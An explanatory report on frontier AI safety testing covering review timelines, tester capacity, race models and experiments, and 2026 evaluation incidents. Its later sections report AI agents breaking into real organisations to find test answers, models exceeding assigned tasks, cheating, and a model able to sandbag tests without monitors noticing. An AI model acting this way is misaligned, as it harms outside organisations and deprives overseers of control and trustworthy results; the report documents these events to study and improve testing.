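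The Congressional Research Service points out that major developers may decline to take part, that the review may be too short to find the risks, and that the order provides no new money. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside expert to catch its mistakes. It recommends adding assessors from federally funded research centres and accepts that this would take more time. Agencies finalised the voluntary arrangement in August, but the White House had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore couldn't tell how long the government expected a review to last.

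The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to setting a minimum. Developers can sign it to show how they comply with the AI Act's duties for the most capable models. Its safety chapter calls for enough time to design, run and analyse tests, and gives at least 20 business days as suitable for most risks and methods. That is about four weeks, the time METR had for GPT-5.

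Under the code, testers should also have enough compute, staff and engineering help during that time, and access suited to the danger they are studying, including to versions of the model with few safeguards. Developers must normally also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developers cannot find anyone qualified.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying law with fines since August 2026. Signatories still don't need the Commission's approval before release, and the 20 days are testing time rather than a fixed wait after training. A developer could use some of them to test an earlier checkpoint and release the finished model soon afterwards.

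### Government testers as a shared queue

CAISI has to divide its testers among rival developers. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give it unreleased models, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that the centre had completed more than 40 assessments by then. That is about two a month since August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic signed. This rate is only a rough measure of capacity, because the assessments differed in size and some involved models already on the market.

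More agreements do not by themselves give the centre more testers. *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026) quotes Jessica Ji of Georgetown University, who says the centre lacks the staff and compute that the companies have for rigorous testing. She thought the new partnerships might help by bringing it more resources.

The centre still has about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, and its leadership has become less stable. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that the government dismissed one director within days of hiring him in April, and that his replacement resigned after a few months. By November the head of NIST was also the centre's acting director, and officials had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. OpenAI had publicly called for more money for the centre.

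CAISSI has stopped publishing its own research, but some joint work still appears. In October the company Scale AI published a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISSI, and FedScoop reports that Scale had used it to test roughly 30 frontier models. A ready-made test like this can save time on later models, but the public can't learn from it what CAISSI found in any particular model before release.

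A simple queue shows why a tester can become slow before it runs out of capacity. The figures here are an illustration and do not describe CAISSI. One testing team can finish an average of two models a month. Developers submit models at random times, and the team takes them one at a time in order of arrival. Some tests take longer than others, also at random. In the standard model of such a queue, the average time from request to result is

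time = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

with capacity and arrivals both in models per month.

| Models arriving per month | Average time from request to result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 month |
| 1.5 | 2 months |
| 1.8 | 5 months |
| 1.9 | 10 months |

The test takes half a month on average in every row, and the rest of the total time is waiting. Raising arrivals from 1.5 to 1.8 a month, an increase of a fifth, more than doubles the total time. Arrivals are still below capacity, but the team rarely has a quiet week to catch up after a long test or a sudden group of requests. At two arrivals a month, the queue grows without limit.

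The numbers depend on how irregular the work is. If every test took exactly half a month, the average at 1.8 arrivals a month would be 2.75 months instead of five. Extra capacity also helps a great deal when the team is busy. Increasing it from 2 to 2.5 models a month would cut the five-month average to about six weeks. A modest budget increase could therefore reduce testing time by a much larger proportion, if the tester can find people to hire.

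In practice, developers won't wait five months for a voluntary test. They will go ahead without a result or ask for a shorter test. Suppose the developers in the example insist on an average of one month from request to result while 1.8 models arrive each month. The team then needs capacity for 2.8 models a month. Without more staff, it has to cut the average test from about 15 days to 11. The overload has shortened the tests, so it can't be detected by looking for long waiting times.

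Each developer's request also delays the others, and it has little reason to take that delay into account. If a company submits a minor update for a full test, a rival's new flagship may get a shorter test. Reviewing only marked jumps in ability, as Sacks prefers, would reduce this problem, but testers would miss any danger that builds up over several small updates.

Bunched releases, like those of November 2026, further lengthen the wait for testing or shorten the tests. Suppose five models reach the team in the example on the same day and each needs half a month of testing. If the team tests them one at a time, the first result comes after half a month and the last after two and a half. If it works on all five at once, every developer waits about two and a half months. If the releases are only one month away, the team has time for the equivalent of two full tests, so each model would get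 two-fifths of one. If the models arrived 20 days apart, each could have a full test without waiting.

Competition pushes launches closer together, because a company that sees a rival about to launch has a reason to bring its own date forward. Developers could reduce the strain on testers by booking slots in advance and spacing out their releases. They would have to give testers reliable dates, but a company may want to keep its launch secret from rivals or change the date when a rival changes its own.

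### Evidence from drug deadlines

Researchers have not yet measured whether a shorter test makes an AI model more dangerous. Drug review is a partial comparison, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed many drugs under fixed time limits. A 1992 law let the agency collect fees from drug companies and hire more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted target times for its decisions. The target was six months for priority drugs and twelve months, later ten, for ordinary drugs.

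*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drug approvals became concentrated in the weeks just before the FDA's review deadlines. The odds of a drug later being withdrawn for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline as for drugs approved at other times. The odds of a later "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious, were 4.4 times as high.

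Withdrawals are rare, so both estimates were very uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1.3 to 27.8 for withdrawals and from 1.2 to 20.5 for warnings. The study was also observational. Difficult drugs may take longer to review and so reach the deadline more often, and they might have had safety problems however long the review lasted. The comparison group partly controls for this, because it included drugs approved after the deadline, which were presumably difficult too.

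FDA staff disputed the result in the same journal, arguing that it depended on errors in the data. Carpenter's team corrected its data and maintained that deadlines were associated with safety problems. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and three other colleagues again found that approvals piled up before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems afterwards. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines had interfered with the last stage of discussion. The direction of the effect is reasonably well supported, but the 2008 figures are too uncertain to measure its size.

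Faster review also had benefits. Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that faster access to drugs under the 1992 law had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that patients lost at most about 56,000 years of life to drugs that were later withdrawn. The law increased the number of reviewers as well as setting deadlines, so faster review could have helped patients on average even if decisions made in the last few weeks before a deadline caused harm.

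The comparison with AI is strongest for the reviewers, because both they and AI testers are small expert staffs who must decide which doubts to pursue before a deadline they didn't choose. But FDA reviewers read the results of trials that took years, while AI testers usually have to produce the evidence themselves before the deadline. If the FDA refuses approval or misses its target date, the company must still wait, whereas an AI evaluator that needs another week can only ask for it. These differences suggest that deadlines could do more damage in AI testing.

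A third difference favours AI, because a developer can change or withdraw a model running on its own computers within hours, whereas patients may already have taken a dangerous drug. This reduces the harm from a mistake only if somebody notices it in time. It doesn't help if the developer has published the model's weights for anyone to download, or if the harm happens before release.

### Tests before internal use

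Most of these time limits count back from the day the developer gives the model to someone outside the company. Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, wrote on X that external release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable model with harmful aims could already do damage during training or internal tests. METR similarly argued, in discussing GPT-5, that developers should ideally assess such risks before or during training.

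By the end of the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each disclosed or faced reports that their models had hacked other organisations during testing (Taylor, 2026, *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*). In OpenAI's case, Hugging Face found and stopped the break-in five days before OpenAI realised that one of its own tests was the source.

Taylor, who set up the US testing centre in 2023 and now runs an AI company, compares current practice with checking a computer chip only at the end of the production line. A failed final test shows that something went wrong but not at which step. Chip makers measure at each step, so they can correct a fault before building on it. Taylor thinks his centre should have placed staff inside the developers from the start, but it had neither the money nor the access.

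Safety problems can also be harder to see from outside the company. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's cheating and other misconduct were fairly obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. But it warned that a future model with fewer visible faults might have learned to hide them. METR argues that ordinary tests before release cannot settle whether a model has done this, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems. OpenAI's own tests make the warning more pressing. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's researchers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without the monitors noticing.

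OpenAI has since moved some of its testing earlier. For Astra, it introduced alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend. The model had to pass them before staff could begin ordinary internal use, and its use was then restricted for a period before engineers could use it widely as a coding agent. OpenAI also paused internal work that did not yet meet its new security rules. OpenAI set and applied these checks itself, while it was waiting to use the model.

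Passing such checks doesn't remove every danger. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that when UK AISI tested Astra, the model acted outside its assigned task in a minority of cases, even when the instructions made the limits explicit. These actions included simulated attacks on software suppliers. An agent with that tendency could cause trouble on a developer's own network as easily as on a customer's.

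Earlier testing can miss abilities that appear only later in training, so a good result from a half-trained model is weak evidence about the finished version. Tests of dangerous abilities can also cause harm, as the hacking incidents showed, so developers need secure places to run them. Chan supports earlier tests and better isolation but doubts that either solves the underlying problem, because it is hard to contain a system much smarter than its builders.

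Testing each model more often also requires more capacity. Suppose each of the 1.5 models arriving every month in the queue example needed a full test during training, another before internal use and a third before release. The team would receive 4.5 requests a month but could complete only two. The EU code asks developers to run lighter tests at set points during development, which would take less work than repeating the full test. This approach needs fast, reusable tests, a clear rule for when a worrying result should lead to a full test, and enough time to run that test.

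## Why racing developers cut safety: models and experiments

A developer that shortens its tests gives up some safety for speed. How much it gives up depends on how close its rivals are and on what it loses if one of them finishes first. Companies rarely disclose how they make this choice, so economists have mostly studied it with mathematical models. There are few experiments with people, and the best field data come from biology.

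### The lead that pays for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended, so a level of 0.7 leaves a 30 per cent chance of disaster.

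A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival's AI succeeds, the payoff is 1 minus the team's "enmity" towards that rival. At enmity 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at enmity 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Enmity between companies can measure how much of the prize a company loses when another wins, even if they aren't hostile to each other.

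When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level is

safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

where the lead is the gap in capability between the first team and the second.

Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2, enmity is 0.5, and the leader prefers a safety level of 0.6. The second team can overtake by setting its safety just under 0.4, which gives it about a 40 per cent chance of a success worth 1, or about 0.4 on average. If it lets the leader win, it has a 60 per cent chance of a success worth 0.5 to it, or 0.3 on average. The second team would therefore overtake, so the leader has to lower its safety to stay in front.

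The leader can stop cutting safety at 0.4. The second team could overtake only by dropping to about 0.2, which is worth 0.2 to it, the same as letting the leader win (half of 0.4). If enmity were 1, the second team would get nothing from the leader's success, and the leader would have to cut safety to 0.2. With the same small lead, the chance of disaster is therefore 60 per cent at the lower enmity and 80 per cent at the higher.

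The second team never wins this race, but the closer it is to the leader, the less safety the leader can choose. With a lead of 0.5, the leader could choose complete safety at enmity 0.5, but only a safety level of 0.5 at enmity 1. Frontier developers have leads of a few months or less, the kind that are dangerous in the model, although nobody knows how to convert months into the model's units.

### More teams and more information

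Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between zero and a maximum. A high maximum means skill matters more than risk-taking. The table applies their formulas with a maximum of 2, so dropping all precautions helps a team as much as raising its capability by half the full range.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.5: two teams | Five teams | Chance of disaster, enmity 1: two teams | Five teams |
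|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 19% | 44% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 23% | 45% | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the danger in every row. When capabilities are public, this happens because the top two of five teams are usually closer in capability than the teams in a two-team race. The leader's average lead over the runner-up is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five.

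When teams have no information, adding more teams strengthens the incentive to cut safety because each team is less likely to win. Suppose two teams at enmity 1 both start with complete safety, and one considers lowering its safety by 0.1. This raises its chance of winning by 5 percentage points. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins now carry a 10 per cent risk of disaster, which cancels the 5-point gain, so it stays safe. With five teams, the cut still adds 5 points, but the team would have won only a fifth of the time, so the extra risk takes away only 2 points.

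Armstrong and colleagues found the race safest when teams didn't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that learns it is weak knows it can win only by taking risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind must cut safety to stay ahead. A team without this information has less reason to cut safety.

The model's other results have exceptions. If enmity is low and risk-taking counts for a lot, the race can be safer when everyone's capability is public than when each team knows only its own. Adding teams can also reduce the danger when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. With a maximum capability of 5 and enmity of 0.5, increasing the number of teams from two to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 per cent to about 1 per cent.

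This is consistent with the assurance problem, where good information makes restraint easier, because that information is about whether a rival will test its model, while the teams in this race learn how capable their rivals are. Confirming that a rival has finished its tests could therefore calm a race, while publishing its capability benchmark scores could intensify it. Frontier developers already know a lot about the capabilities of each other's released models, because anyone can test them, but they know much less about the models rivals are still using in-house.

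Armstrong and colleagues simplify the race by assuming that there is a single finish line, that the losers' precautions don't matter, and that each team chooses its safety level once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) instead let rivals slow down and respond to each other. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that more safety always means less speed. But some safety work makes a product easier to sell, so a company has a reason to do it even in a close race.

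### How the number of companies changes the race

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models competition between firms to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which delays AGI but lowers the risk of "doom", a catastrophe that harms everyone.

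If more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger part of its share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. The fixed total matters to this result because the researchers compare different ways of dividing one pool. A fixed total is a fair description of frontier AI over the next year or two, since rival developers depend on the same few chip and memory factories. It is less accurate over a decade, because a new company's money could help pay for factories that would not otherwise exist.

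The researchers also identify a critical number of firms, above which a firm no longer expects to benefit from reaching AGI. It expects reaching AGI to do it more harm than good, but races anyway. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work, quotes Dziuda's explanation: "Because other firms are racing." Dropping out gives a firm no protection, because a catastrophe would harm it whether or not it had taken part.

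A firm may join a race to build AGI even if it would prefer that nobody built it, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a successful AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it and nothing to its rival, while a catastrophe is worth −20 to each. If the winner's AGI has a 40 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, winning is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2, which is worse than the 0 the firm would get if nobody built AGI. But if its rival is going ahead regardless, staying out is worth −0.4 × 20, or −8. Joining the race is better because it gives the firm an even chance of −2 or −8, an average of −5.

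The firm would join even if doing so made the race more dangerous. If its entry raised the chance of catastrophe from 40 to 50 per cent, its expected payoff would be −7.5, still slightly better than the −8 from staying out. This result depends on the hazard being shared. If a catastrophe harmed only the firm that caused it, staying out would be worth 0 and the firm would not race.

This may help explain why the heads of AI companies warn about their technology while spending billions to develop it. Bueno de Mesquita adds that a firm in this position could want industry-wide rules out of self-interest, because the rules would reduce the pressure to keep up with rivals. A company that expects to profit could make the same statements, so they are weak evidence for the model.

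Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can reduce the danger only when the number of competitors is below the critical number, because firms can then use the extra resources to improve safety as well as speed. Above that number, the danger rises. Jensen and colleagues found a similar reversal in their model of compute prices, which depended on how quickly systems become harder to make safe as they become more capable. A government that wanted to make AI safer by restricting compute would have to understand both the technology and the market, and it doesn't have good measurements of either.

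Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues see possible benefits in mergers, commitments by individual firms and a cautious public AI project. If a firm can convince its rivals that it will put more into safety, the rivals should slow down too. A public project that put safety first could also lead private firms to take more care.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a related model in which individual companies don't always race harder as their number grows. If each company's research adds a fixed amount of danger, each may devote a smaller share of its compute to capability research when others join. The total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates, because more companies are creating danger. These figures come from an illustrative scenario and do not estimate the risk from any real company.

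### Releasing first or waiting for a rival

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies that each have a finished product and must decide whether to release it in the first of two periods or wait. Each product may have a dangerous fault. A company that releases in the first period finds out whether its product is safe and withdraws it if it isn't. A company that waits tests its product privately and may miss a fault. If the first product on the market is safe, it keeps more than half of the customers when a rival arrives.

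Suppose a safe product that serves the whole market earns 100 in each period, and an unsafe one costs its maker 1,000. If both companies are on the market, each earns or loses half as much. Each product independently has a 10 per cent chance of a fault, and private tests catch every fault. An early release then loses 10 on average in the first period (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10). The table applies the model's formulas to company A for three sizes of first-mover advantage.

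| What the companies do | A's expected profit if the first product keeps 55% of the market | If it keeps 60% | If it keeps 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 49.5 | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| A releases early, B waits | 43.6 | 47.6 | 55.7 |
| A waits, B releases early | 45.5 | 41.4 | 33.3 |
| Both release early | 44.5 | 44.5 | 44.5 |

In all three cases, the two companies do best together if both wait. If the first product keeps 55 per cent of the market, each company waits whatever the other does. At 70 per cent, each releases early whatever the other does, and both end up with 44.5 instead of the 49.5 they would get by waiting, as in a prisoner's dilemma. At 60 per cent, they face an assurance problem, in which each prefers to wait if the other waits and to release early if the other does. Choi and colleagues call an early release by both companies in this case a race driven by "fear of missing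 out".

The companies' products and tests are the same in every column, so the rush comes entirely from the first-mover advantage. A rush is also more likely if the two products tend to have the same faults, as they might if both companies build them in similar ways. Then, if one product is safe, the other probably is too, so the companies are more likely to have to share the market later, which makes being first matter more.

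Shared faults can also have the opposite effect when private tests are poor. If the products are alike enough, a company can learn whether its own is safe by watching its rival's. Suppose the chance of a fault is 15 per cent, the products are either both safe or both unsafe, private tests catch only 72 per cent of faults, and the first product keeps 55 per cent of the market. If both companies wait, each expects to gain 6.4. If one releases early, it expects to lose 18.3, while the other expects to gain 38.3 because it can wait and release its own product only if the first proves safe.

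The two companies would expect a combined profit of 20 if one released first, and about 13 if both waited. Neither wants to be the one that takes the loss, so both wait. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry because it lowers the companies' combined profit. But the public does best when neither company releases early, if a fault would do great harm to society and later benefits do not count for much more than present ones.

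The value of learning from a rival depends on companies building similar products, on a release quickly revealing any danger, and on a company being able to withdraw its product before it does further harm. An outsider may take months to discover how to misuse a model, and nobody can recall published weights. If the harm is permanent, an early release still produces information, but too late for the company to prevent that harm.

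The size of the first-mover advantage for AI companies is uncertain. Choi and colleagues list several possible sources, including user data, customers' switching costs, and the help that a better model gives its developer in building the next one. Anthropic's reliance on very recent models for most of its revenue suggests a smaller advantage, because customers who switch to new models so readily may not stay long with the company that was first. The benefit to research could last longer, but a developer starts to get it when its own staff use the model, even if it never releases the model.

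### People in a laboratory race

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how people behave when they can gain speed by taking risks. They had 341 participants play an AI race in pairs. Both researchers later worked on *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), a study that put language models in the same game. It describes the rules and reanalyses the human data.

In each round both players choose at the same time between a safe step, which moves them forward by 1, and an unsafe step, which moves them forward by 1.5. They also earn a small payoff that depends on both choices:

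| A player's choice | Payoff if the opponent plays safe | Payoff if the opponent plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The race lasts at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it has a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so the average race has nine rounds and the players never know which will be the last. The player who has gone furthest wins a prize of 100, and players who tie share it.

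The winner then risks losing both the prize and the earlier payoffs. This risk equals the race's maximum (10, 60 or 90 per cent) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner played unsafe. For example, a winner who played unsafe in six of nine rounds under the 60 per cent maximum would have a 40 per cent chance of losing everything. The loser gets no prize but keeps the earlier payoffs, however often that player played unsafe.

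An unsafe step always earns more in that round, but two players who both take many can do badly in the end. In a nine-round race, two players who always play safe receive 59 each (half the prize plus nine rounds at 1.0). Two who always play unsafe would receive 68 each, but each has a 90 per cent chance, the maximum, of losing it all, so each expects 6.8.

Even so, a player is strongly tempted to take one unsafe step, because that is enough to win the whole prize if the opponent always plays safe. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, the step carries a 10 per cent risk and raises the player's expected payoff from 59 to about 99. The opponent can take the same step, and once both have, they are level again but face more risk than before. Armstrong and colleagues describe the same kind of ratchet, in which each team cuts its precautions slightly in response to the others.

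Domingos and Han compared the players with a mathematical model in which successful strategies spread through a population. The model includes only four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two that copy the opponent's last move, one starting safe and the other unsafe. It predicts unsafe play 99 per cent of the time under the 10 per cent maximum, 98 per cent under the 60 per cent maximum, and 2 per cent under the 90 per cent maximum.

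Domingos and Han found no clear difference in people's unsafe play between the two higher-risk conditions, although the model predicts a collapse between them. They had committed to this comparison before collecting the data. Across all three conditions, people played unsafe in 56 per cent of the first five rounds.

A player's next choice was most strongly related to what the opponent had just done. Players were more likely to choose an unsafe step if the opponent had just taken one, if they were behind, or if their own first step had been unsafe. These patterns come from exploratory analysis and were not specified in advance, so another experiment should check them.

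Before the race, the participants also completed a paid test of their attitude to risk. The results had almost no correlation with how often they played unsafe (−0.015). Winners played unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers, as expected when unsafe steps go further, so the rules tended to reward the less careful player.

### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had seven commercial language models play the two-player game and collected 60 records of play from each. The averages for the first five rounds differed widely.

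| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% |

The seventh model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but more than half of its games did not fit any common pattern of play. When the researchers grouped similar games, human players appeared in all 11 groups, but most models appeared in only a few. Claude Opus 5's average is also misleading, because it almost always played unsafe when the risk was low and almost never when it was high.

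The wording of the instructions could change a model's behaviour more than the race did. Pham and colleagues told some models that they were playing for an executive whose attitude to risk was described at one of six levels. Changing the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A model's unsafe choices are therefore poor evidence that it has a settled preference for risk.

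The researchers also tested whether a small model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could follow the game, using 685 questions. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the race only 22 per cent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent. When the researchers showed it the consequences of each choice in the current round, its unsafe play rose from 52 to 61 per cent, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. They did not report the same test for the seven commercial models, which may understand the game much better.

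In races with three to five players, adding a competitor had no consistent effect on how often the models played unsafe. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16 per cent of the time with three players, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 per cent. The payoffs and instructions changed along with the number of players, so these 180 races neither confirm nor refute the prediction that more competitors make a race more dangerous.

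The human results are better evidence about companies than the models' results are, but we can't use either to predict how often a real developer will cut a test short. Each participant played alone for a few minutes, while a company has a board, lawyers, safety staff and months to decide. Participants also couldn't talk to each other, and no regulator could punish them.

The biggest difference is that an unsafe step in this game endangers only the player who takes it, and only if that player wins. The game therefore leaves out the shared hazard that the result of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues depends on. Players took the risk more than half the time even though they alone would bear the loss. A company that bears only part of the loss has less reason to hold back, though it may also be better than a volunteer in an experiment at judging the odds.

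The tendency to copy an opponent's last move is the result most likely to apply outside the laboratory. It suggests that whether a company cuts safety may depend more on what it believes its rivals have just done than on its general attitude to risk. If so, other developers could follow when one visibly takes a shortcut.

### Scientific races in structural biology

Better evidence about real organisations comes from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Several teams may work on the same protein without cooperating, and the first to publish gets most of the credit. The teams deposit their structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which records standard measures of how well each structure fits the experimental data. Outsiders can therefore compare the quality of rushed and unhurried work, which is rarely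 possible with AI safety tests.

In *Scooped!* (2025), Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein first measured the penalty for losing a research race. A team that lost was 2.5 per cent less likely to publish its work and 18 per cent less likely to publish in a leading journal, and its papers received about a fifth fewer citations. The losing paper still received a little under half of the two papers' combined citations. The structural biologists they surveyed expected a heavier penalty than Hill and Stein found, so fear of a rival may have made them hurry more than the actual penalty justified.

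In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Hill and Stein examined how competition affected research on protein structures. They estimated how important each structure was likely to be from information available before anyone had solved it. Structures that looked more important attracted more competing teams, and scientists finished them faster but with lower-quality results. Scientists therefore rushed most on the proteins that other researchers were most likely to need.

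The structures of important proteins might be harder to determine well, which would lower quality even without a race. To check this, Hill and Stein looked at scientists in large publicly funded projects whose main job was to add structures to the archive. These scientists had less to gain from publishing first. The links between a structure's importance, the speed of the work and the structure's quality were weaker for them, which suggests that competition caused much of the effect. However, scientists were not randomly assigned to the two groups, which may have differed in other ways.

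In an earlier version of the paper, Hill and Stein estimated the cost of improving the low-quality structures since the archive opened in 1971 at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion. Much of that cost falls on people other than the scientists who hurried, just as much of the harm from a poorly tested model falls on people other than its developer. A later team can solve a protein's structure again and replace the bad one, but a developer may not be able to undo the harm from a dangerous model by releasing a better one.

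## How rushed or unqualified participants endanger the others

An AI developer that rushes, or lacks the skill to test safely, can harm others, as did the scientists who hurried their protein structures. Its models may damage outsiders during a test. If it uses a faulty testing firm, its rivals may be using the same one. After an accident, the whole industry may lose public trust or face sudden new rules. Careful rivals may also feel they have to hurry to keep up. The accidents of 2026 are good evidence that models damaged outsiders and that several developers shared a faulty tester. There is less evidence about lost trust, new rules and the pressure on rivals.

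### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several of its models, including a research model it did not plan to release. Some of the agents got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that stores and shares AI models and data. They were trying to find answers to test questions they could not solve.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes several organisational failures. In late May one of the company's teams noticed an agent leaving messages for others and some agents using the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this was. Engineers repaired the affected system, and the tests resumed within days. OpenAI already had software that monitors a model's reasoning for signs of misconduct, but was not running it on these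 tests. The company estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

The choice of test made misconduct more likely. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier methods the longer they worked. OpenAI later found that running them with the public ChatGPT's instructions and software could reduce their tendency to attack the surrounding systems more than a hundredfold. It had left such protections off to measure what the models could do without them.

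OpenAI ran and supervised these tests itself, although the tasks came from ExploitGym, a published set of hacking problems. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) links the Hugging Face breach to Irregular, an Israeli firm that tests models for several developers, but OpenAI (2026) says its accident at Irregular was a separate case.

Outsiders have examined only part of what went wrong. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to review the events of 7 to 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company had missed in the preceding weeks. Most of what the public knows about those signs comes from OpenAI.

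The company has since written clearer rules about who can stop a test and who can approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also giving its monitoring software much more compute, though it does not claim that a compute shortage kept the monitors off the July tests.

### One tester and four developers

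OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 test runs. On 30 July, it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations in six of those runs.

Irregular built the test environments for all six runs. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In four runs, a model attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 real computers, including one at a security company. In the last, a model broke into an unrelated company and stopped once it realised the target was real.

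Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July. Over the following weeks, it emerged that three other developers had had accidents in Irregular's tests. The table combines the companies' statements with reports in Sabin (2026), *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, and The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*.

| Developer | Whose systems its models entered | How the developer found out | When the public found out |
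|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three organisations | Its own review, 23–24 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI | One website | Irregular told it on 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | One company | Irregular told it in late July | Early August |
| Google | Three companies | Irregular told it in late July | 18 September |

Adding up the second column would probably count some victims twice, because Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that models from several customers attacked the same real website. At least one of Anthropic's accidents happened in April, and Google's happened in May. If anyone had noticed the open connection in April, Google's models might never have reached those companies.

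Irregular accepts that its staff chose the fictional name and failed to spot the real website. Responsibility for the internet connection is less clear. OpenAI and Anthropic both call it a misconfiguration, and Anthropic adds that either company could have caught it by checking the connections beforehand or monitoring the tests. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, and that these tests typically used the internet. If so, each side may have assumed the other was controlling the connection.

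Irregular traces the accidents to a single test scenario. But Anthropic reports that its three incidents came from three different scenarios, so replacing one badly chosen name would not have prevented them all. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that accidents with a common cause are still separate accidents. He also pointed out that Irregular gave no dates or other details that an outsider could check. The firm has not published the total number of incidents.

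Irregular has since cut off internet access for every model it tests, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). This makes the tests safer but less realistic, since real attackers use the internet.

UK AISI, a well-funded government institute, made a mistake similar to Irregular's in the same month. It deliberately gave models internet access so that they could download tools, but did not tell them clearly what else they could use it for. It found 19 cases in which models went beyond the test, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another developer's models. In one, Sol used a credential that the other developer's agent had left in public. But UK AISI noticed unusual activity three days after the test began, stopped it within about an hour, and later published the number of cases and when it had detected them. It found no evidence of harm.

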